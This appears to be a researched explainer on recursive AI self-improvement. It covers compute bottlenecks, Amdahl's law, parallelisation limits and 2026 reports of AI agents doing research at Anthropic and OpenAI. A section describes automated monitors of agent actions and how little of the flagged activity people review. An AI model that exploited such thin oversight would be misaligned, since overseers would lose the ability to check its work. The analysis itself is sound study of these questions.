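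One reply was that the automated company could aim for a smaller model. If it trained with 10²⁵ FLOP instead of a thousand times more, it could run many experiments close to full size. Using that much less compute would set it back by the equivalent of just over four years of algorithmic progress, but if its research were 20 times faster, it would catch up in under three months. The plan would fail if the important discoveries only worked on larger models, just as feedback training may not have worked on GPT-2.

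Another reply was that if the objection were right, past discoveries would now be useless, because researchers made them on models that are tiny by today's standards. But developers still use transformers, which date from 2017. This reply doesn't answer the objection, because the critics could accept that old discoveries are still useful and maintain that each new one takes a larger experiment than the last.

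In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far labour can replace compute by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how strongly companies shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, research eventually reaches a limit that more researchers can't overcome.

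Suppose labour and compute have equal weight in research and compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers could only double research effort, and the 900-fold increase from the interviews would not quite double it. If σ is 2.58, the same increase would raise research effort about 300-fold.

Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee, which gave an estimate of 2.58. They then counted experiments relative to the size of each company's training runs. By that measure each experiment became more expensive, because the runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, and the estimate dropped to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable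 from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their second model, and they acknowledge that the model's estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute varied.

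If the second estimate is right, the loop in Forethought's model breaks down. With σ below 1 and fixed hardware, progress could accelerate indefinitely only if each discovery made the next ones easier to find. Whitfill and Wu considered this condition fairly implausible, because it would mean that progress could accelerate without limit even with a constant number of human researchers.

More than a year later, Chan and colleagues still described the evidence on compute as mixed. They thought a software explosion would be impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but they didn't know whether that is necessary. Small experiments may reveal little about large models. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve those extrapolations. Aschenbrenner's suggestion that automated researchers would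 choose better experiments relies on the same possibility.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that, besides experiments, running the AI researchers and training their successors take compute, and that a shortage for either would also weaken the self-improvement loop. A developer with a fixed number of chips can relieve a shortage in one of these three uses only by taking compute from another.

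### Amdahl's law and the last one percent

Aschenbrenner's example of partly automated research relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the speed of the whole. A critic of AI 2027 applied the law to the scenario's largest multipliers. Suppose that AI research consists of 200 activities, and that AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 and moderately better at 40. If the other ten make up 1 percent of the work and AI doesn't help with them, research can't go more than 100 times as fast.

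A defender of the scenario replied that its later multipliers apply to a more advanced AI than the superhuman coder. This AI, the superhuman AI researcher, can do the whole job of the best human researcher, but faster and in large numbers. Even if it is no better than a person at the last ten activities, it can do them 30 times as fast. The limit then rises from 100 to 3,000, or higher if several copies can share the work.

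The critic answered that speed doesn't help if the quality is too low. Copies that choose experiments badly would just do so very quickly, and people would still have to choose. The defender accepted that this could happen before AI reaches the milestone, but not after, because by definition AI then does the job as well as the best person. If it also works 30 times as fast, automation alone no longer sets a lower limit, and any remaining objection has to be about compute or the time that experiments take.

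By the end, the critic and the defender disagreed mainly about how long it would take to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher. The estimate in the forecast behind the scenario was roughly 1.5 to 10 years if human researchers did the work alone. The critic considered this too short, because building a better model also involves collecting data, testing for safety and running very large computer systems, and typical machine-learning researchers aren't trained to do much of this. The defender thought an AI capable of the rest could learn these skills quickly, but also thought the scenario's multipliers were too high.

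Amdahl's law is therefore a stronger objection to the early stages of AI 2027 than to the later ones. While people still do some of the work, extra copies help less and less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this with separate terms for efficiency and capability. Efficiency lets the same chips do more of the tasks AI can already do, while capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the model, a shortage in one kind of task holds back total output, so extra copies can't fully make up for the tasks they can't do. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't show how much a fully automated company would gain.

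### Trammell's limit on parallel work

With an exponent of 0.4, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 32 percent, whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this can't hold for very large workforces. He thinks that there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at any given time, and that anyone beyond that limit adds nothing.

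His argument starts from a difference between ideas and ordinary goods. A factory owner who doubles all the workers, machines and materials can at least double output. A second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because one copy of an algorithm is as useful as two. More researchers therefore help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

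Some of those tasks also have to be done in order. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably several times. In AI research, each step of a training run depends on the one before. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening a single run takes better technology, such as faster chips.

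A company also could not avoid the problem by trying every possible model at once. If a model had 10 trillion parameters and each could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, far too many even to store.

Trammell therefore adds a quantity he calls parallelization technology to the usual models. It includes anything that helps researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work, such as Anthropic's system for running teams of AI agents. Effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them in parallel. For example, if a company's tools allow 100,000 researchers to work usefully at once, 20 million would make no faster progress than 100,000. Without that limit, and with an exponent of 0.4, the 20 million would make progress about eight times as fast.

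Better tools can raise the limit, but people or AI systems have to invent those tools, and that research has limits of its own. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- **The limit rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort.** It then makes no difference, and the usual models give the right answer.
- **The limit rises faster than technology in general but more slowly than the supply of research effort.** Progress still accelerates without end, but more slowly than the usual models predict.
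- **The limit rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth.** Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

The historical estimates of r can't distinguish between these cases. Trammell believes that researchers have usually been scarcer than the means of coordinating them, so past data would show little sign of a limit. He agrees that an r below 1 would rule out an explosion on fixed inputs, but in his model an r above 1, such as the 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite, would not be enough to predict one.

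He concedes that AI copies may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same weights and information, and they can share code and experimental records without years of training. Replacing human researchers with AI could therefore raise the limit a great deal, but only once. If the workforce then kept growing quickly, it could reach the new limit too.

Being identical is also a disadvantage, because copies of today's models share many of the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. In his comparison, Greenblatt explicitly assumes that AutomatedCorp has solved this problem. Trammell expects developers to solve it eventually, because neural networks are far easier to change than human brains, and AI teams might then become more varied than human ones.

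Trammell's limit applies only to the number of researchers working in parallel. Progress could also speed up because each copy becomes more intelligent or develops research taste, which is central to the AI Futures Model. AI researchers also presumably wouldn't leave to found competing companies, and in some economic models their staying would help progress considerably. Trammell still expects automation to speed up innovation greatly, and he doesn't claim that the limit will necessarily delay an explosion. He argues that nobody can predict when one would happen without knowing how high the limit is and how fast it can rise.

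Hardly anyone has tried to measure this, so he proposes an experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT more efficient to train, and record how much each group achieves in a fixed time. At some size, additional agents would mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far those tools raise the limit. Because every group would start from the same point, the experiment could separate the losses from working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which historical data mix together. But NanoGPT takes little compute to train, so the results would reveal much more about duplication and coordination than about frontier experiments that take months.

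## 2026: what AI companies report about their agents

In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time, by its own count. An agent is a copy of a model that uses tools such as a code editor to work through a task. The company published the figure on 17 September, along with several others that it plans to update regularly, so that outsiders can follow how much of AI development is now done by AI.

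According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the figure of 30,000 covers only the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most. A count like this also doesn't show how fast each agent runs, how long it waits for programs to finish, or whether an agent that starts three helpers counts as one or four.

The company also reports that an automated monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, which gives a rough idea of how busy the agents are. If all of the decisions came from these 30,000 agents, each agent made about 1,100 a day, or one every 80 seconds. A person at a keyboard acts more often than that, but a single agent decision may rewrite a whole file or start an experiment. The figure therefore doesn't test Amodei's guess that AI would take ten actions for each human action.

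### How Anthropic rates its own automation

Anthropic also reported that Claude, its family of models, "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic calls this measure the Anthropic R&D Automation Index and describes it as a prototype.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI with six levels, AL0 to AL5. At AL0, AI has no part in the work. At AL3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without a person.

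More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, which leaves at least 64 percent at AL3, where people still direct the AI closely. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5, so by its own account none of the 30,000 agents completely replaces a researcher. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* reports that Claude led 1 percent of the work in March, so almost all of the rise came within about five months.

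Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records. Epoch AI, which is independent, supplied only the scale. The result could be biased in either direction. For example, written records may miss decisions that people made in conversation, which would make AI's share look too large. The percentage also depends on how the raters divide the work, since a hundred small repairs could count for more than one decision about what to train next.

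Even if the 26 percent figure is accurate, Amdahl's law implies that research would go only about 1.35 times as fast if AI finished that share of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before. The AL3 work presumably goes faster too, but the index doesn't measure by how much.

### OpenAI's research intern

Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

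"Can carry out" is a fairly weak requirement. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them between January and July. Success rates generally rose, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The analysis leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. By this evidence, OpenAI's agents often needed help within a day's work, whereas Steinhardt expected GPT-2030 to manage several days alone.

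OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so each person at work had on average about 25 hours of agent time, or roughly one agent running around the clock. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the human total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

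The same agents look like three extra workers when counted by running time, but perhaps a couple of hundred when counted by tokens. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, went through more than $600 of model output and other processing a day at OpenAI's public prices. At the GPT-5 price that Epoch AI used, 1 cent per thousand tokens, $600 buys 60 million tokens. A person thinking at 500 tokens a minute would need 2,000 hours, or a full working year, to produce that many. The token-based count could be lower, because newer models may cost more per token and part of the bill is for text that the agents read.

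OpenAI also sorted the agents' tokens by type of work. In January, most went to writing code for research and infrastructure. By August, the agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens, but planning takes fewer words than programming, so that share may understate its importance. Researchers were asking for less technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one team had stopped holding office hours for them.

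OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its computing power had also grown a lot, so agents may not have caused the increase. The company warned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than these measures suggest.

OpenAI's figures for the summer are harder to interpret because the company was restricting some of the work. On 7 August it moved experiments on Astra, its most advanced model, into more secure facilities. In the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59 percent, but researchers offset about 85 percent of the decline by moving chips to other models. The restriction therefore had little effect on total training in the workloads OpenAI analysed, although the replacement work may have been less valuable.

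### Eight times the code, less than twice the research

Anthropic has published several measures of how much AI speeds up its staff, and those closer to research show smaller gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues, cites two. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the company's April report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive.

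The third figure comes from Anthropic's August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

There are good reasons for the gap. Longer code isn't necessarily better, and engineers do more than write code. According to The Decoder, human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by the time of its June report on AI-built AI. People may also misjudge how much a tool helps them. In a METR survey from May, technical workers estimated a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times. METR is independent of the AI companies, but its survey still relied on self-reports.

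Cunningham and his colleagues use these estimates to ask whether AI is already strong enough to keep accelerating its own development. In their model, the feedback loop has three parts:

- **Research into efficiency.** Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research inputs have also roughly tripled. One percent more research effort therefore produces about 1 percent more efficiency, which is an r of 1 in Forethought's terms.
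- **Efficiency into capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points.
- **Capability back into research.** This is the unknown part, the percentage by which one more point raises research effort.

The strength of the loop is the product of the three. Progress can accelerate without more staff or chips only if that product is above 1, so each extra point has to raise research effort by at least 15 percent (1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15).

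To estimate the actual figure roughly, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI made engineers four times as productive over that interval, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent, because sixteen 9 percent increases compound to roughly a factor of four. At that rate, the loop has about 60 percent of the strength it needs.

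The true figure for this period is probably lower. The paper calls the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and notes that labour is only one input to research. The survey was also about Mythos Preview, a different model from the one used for the 16 points. If the gain was 1.4 to 2 times, as in METR's survey, each point added only 2 to 4 percent.

But this is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point is likely growing. One sign is that the share of OpenAI's research compute used for running internal coding agents rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. This shift is better evidence than a survey would be that OpenAI finds the agents useful, because the company could have used those chips to run experiments. It doesn't show how much the agents sped up research.

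The paper also describes how AI could cause a burst of progress that soon ends. AI may quickly improve some parts of a system while other parts hold it back, or progress may approach a natural limit. For example, if the low-level programs that run on a chip already reach half of its maximum speed, even perfect programs could run only twice as fast. The authors think AI is likely to help most where success is easy to check, so such a burst could make models much better at optimising code without making them much better at other work.

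### More code for people to review

The best independent evidence on how agents affect a large staff comes from a company that doesn't build frontier models. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it.

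The firm supplied its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis. Output rose from 21 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers compared each one's output before and after, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for other trends. Their main estimate was that AI raised output by 46 percent, and most of the gain came as developers used the tools more. Two stricter methods gave gains of only about 14 to 18 percent, and one of those results wasn't statistically significant. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

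Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Anthropic's coding tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. At public prices, the median OpenAI researcher uses $856 worth of AI in about a day and a half.

Reviewers had trouble keeping up. The firm was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Meanwhile, the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, which suggests that quality hadn't suddenly collapsed, though this coarse measure would miss many slower problems.

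The decline in human review may be smaller elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations with AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and this share hardly changed over time. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors accounted for much of it. Reviewers were leaving fewer comments per line on all kinds of code, including human-written code.

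Anthropic has mostly automated another kind of oversight, the search for dangerous behaviour. Its monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked more than 21,000, or about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automatic review, and people see only about 50 of them. These systems don't judge the quality of the research. If each of 30,000 agents needed ten minutes of a person's attention every five hours, as in the earlier example based on Steinhardt's forecast, 1,000 people would need to be on duty at all times.

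### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Most tests of AI research ability give agents a score to improve, such as the training speed of a small model. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on something closer to a whole research project. The research questions came from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and one or more of that paper's authors then graded the agent's work as a conference reviewer would.

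The two questions were how to control a language model's persona and how to detect when the inputs to a model for tabular data no longer resemble its training data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional credits for GPU experiments.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They didn't get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, although nine of eleven collaborators had expected that before the test. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing very hard to follow.

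The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human researchers, but dropped them after small, inconclusive tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When automatic reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added qualifications instead of rethinking the work. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. This complicates any forecast based on the number of tokens, because these agents could have done more thinking but did not.

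Anthropic's own evidence on judgement is more favourable. The company compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, and Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. The two results are compatible because Anthropic tested individual decisions, while the agents in the independent study had to manage a whole project. Choosing a good next step is easier than recognising, after days of work, that a project has reached a dead end.

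Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers were also co-authors of the study, knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems, so the first agent's software probably didn't cause them. Both companies have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with some of them.

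Developers might also be able to train agents on automatic reviews, since the automatic reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts did. But both papers were bad, so nobody could tell whether the reviewers recognised poor research or would have rejected any paper. The answer matters for *AI 2027*, in which AI learns research taste within months.

### Measured against AI 2027

The scenario has 200,000 copies of Agent-3 working at OpenBrain in March 2027. Anthropic's count would have to grow almost sevenfold in the seven months after August 2026 to match that number. This is possible, given how quickly OpenAI's use of agents grew, but a match would be little evidence that the scenario was right, because Anthropic counts any agent at work on its platform, while OpenBrain's copies do all of the company's coding at 30 times human speed.

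The difference in output is probably much larger than the difference in the number of agents. If each of the 30,000 agents wrote 50 tokens a second without pausing, they would produce 1.5 million tokens a second, as much as 180,000 people at Steinhardt's rate. The scenario's March workforce produces about 80 million tokens a second, more than 50 times as much. Real agents pause, so 180,000 is more likely too high than too low, unless they run much faster than 50 tokens a second.

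| | Companies' reports, mid-2026 | *AI 2027* | Are they comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | About 30,000 on Anthropic's main platform | 200,000 in March 2027 | Poorly: Anthropic's agents have no stated speed or level of skill |
| Agents per researcher | About one running at all times at OpenAI | At least 30 per research engineer for a superhuman coder | No: OpenAI reports actual use, the milestone what a company could run |
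| Share of compute | Up 100-fold in six months at OpenAI, for internal coding agents | 6% for AI researchers in early 2027 | No: OpenAI gave the growth, not the share |
| Speed of research | Less than 2× at Anthropic | 1.5× in early 2026, 3× in January 2027 | Roughly |

Research speed is the best of these comparisons, because both figures measure progress with AI relative to progress without it. By August 2026 the scenario's multiplier would be between 1.5 and 3, so Anthropic's "less than 2" could be on schedule or somewhat behind. Anthropic's figure is its own estimate, and the scenario's multiplier covers only algorithmic progress, at a company that is ahead of all its rivals.

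The progress that the companies report is further behind the timetable that Redwood Research worked out for Amodei's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. On that timetable, by September 2026 AI would do most engineering tasks that take many months and make research engineers five times as fast. That month, OpenAI claimed only that its AI could do tasks of up to a few days, often with human help. In April, Anthropic's staff had estimated a fourfold gain, which taken literally would put the company ahead of the timetable. But METR's range of 1.4 to 2 is closer to the 1.8 that Redwood Research itself expected for the end of the year.
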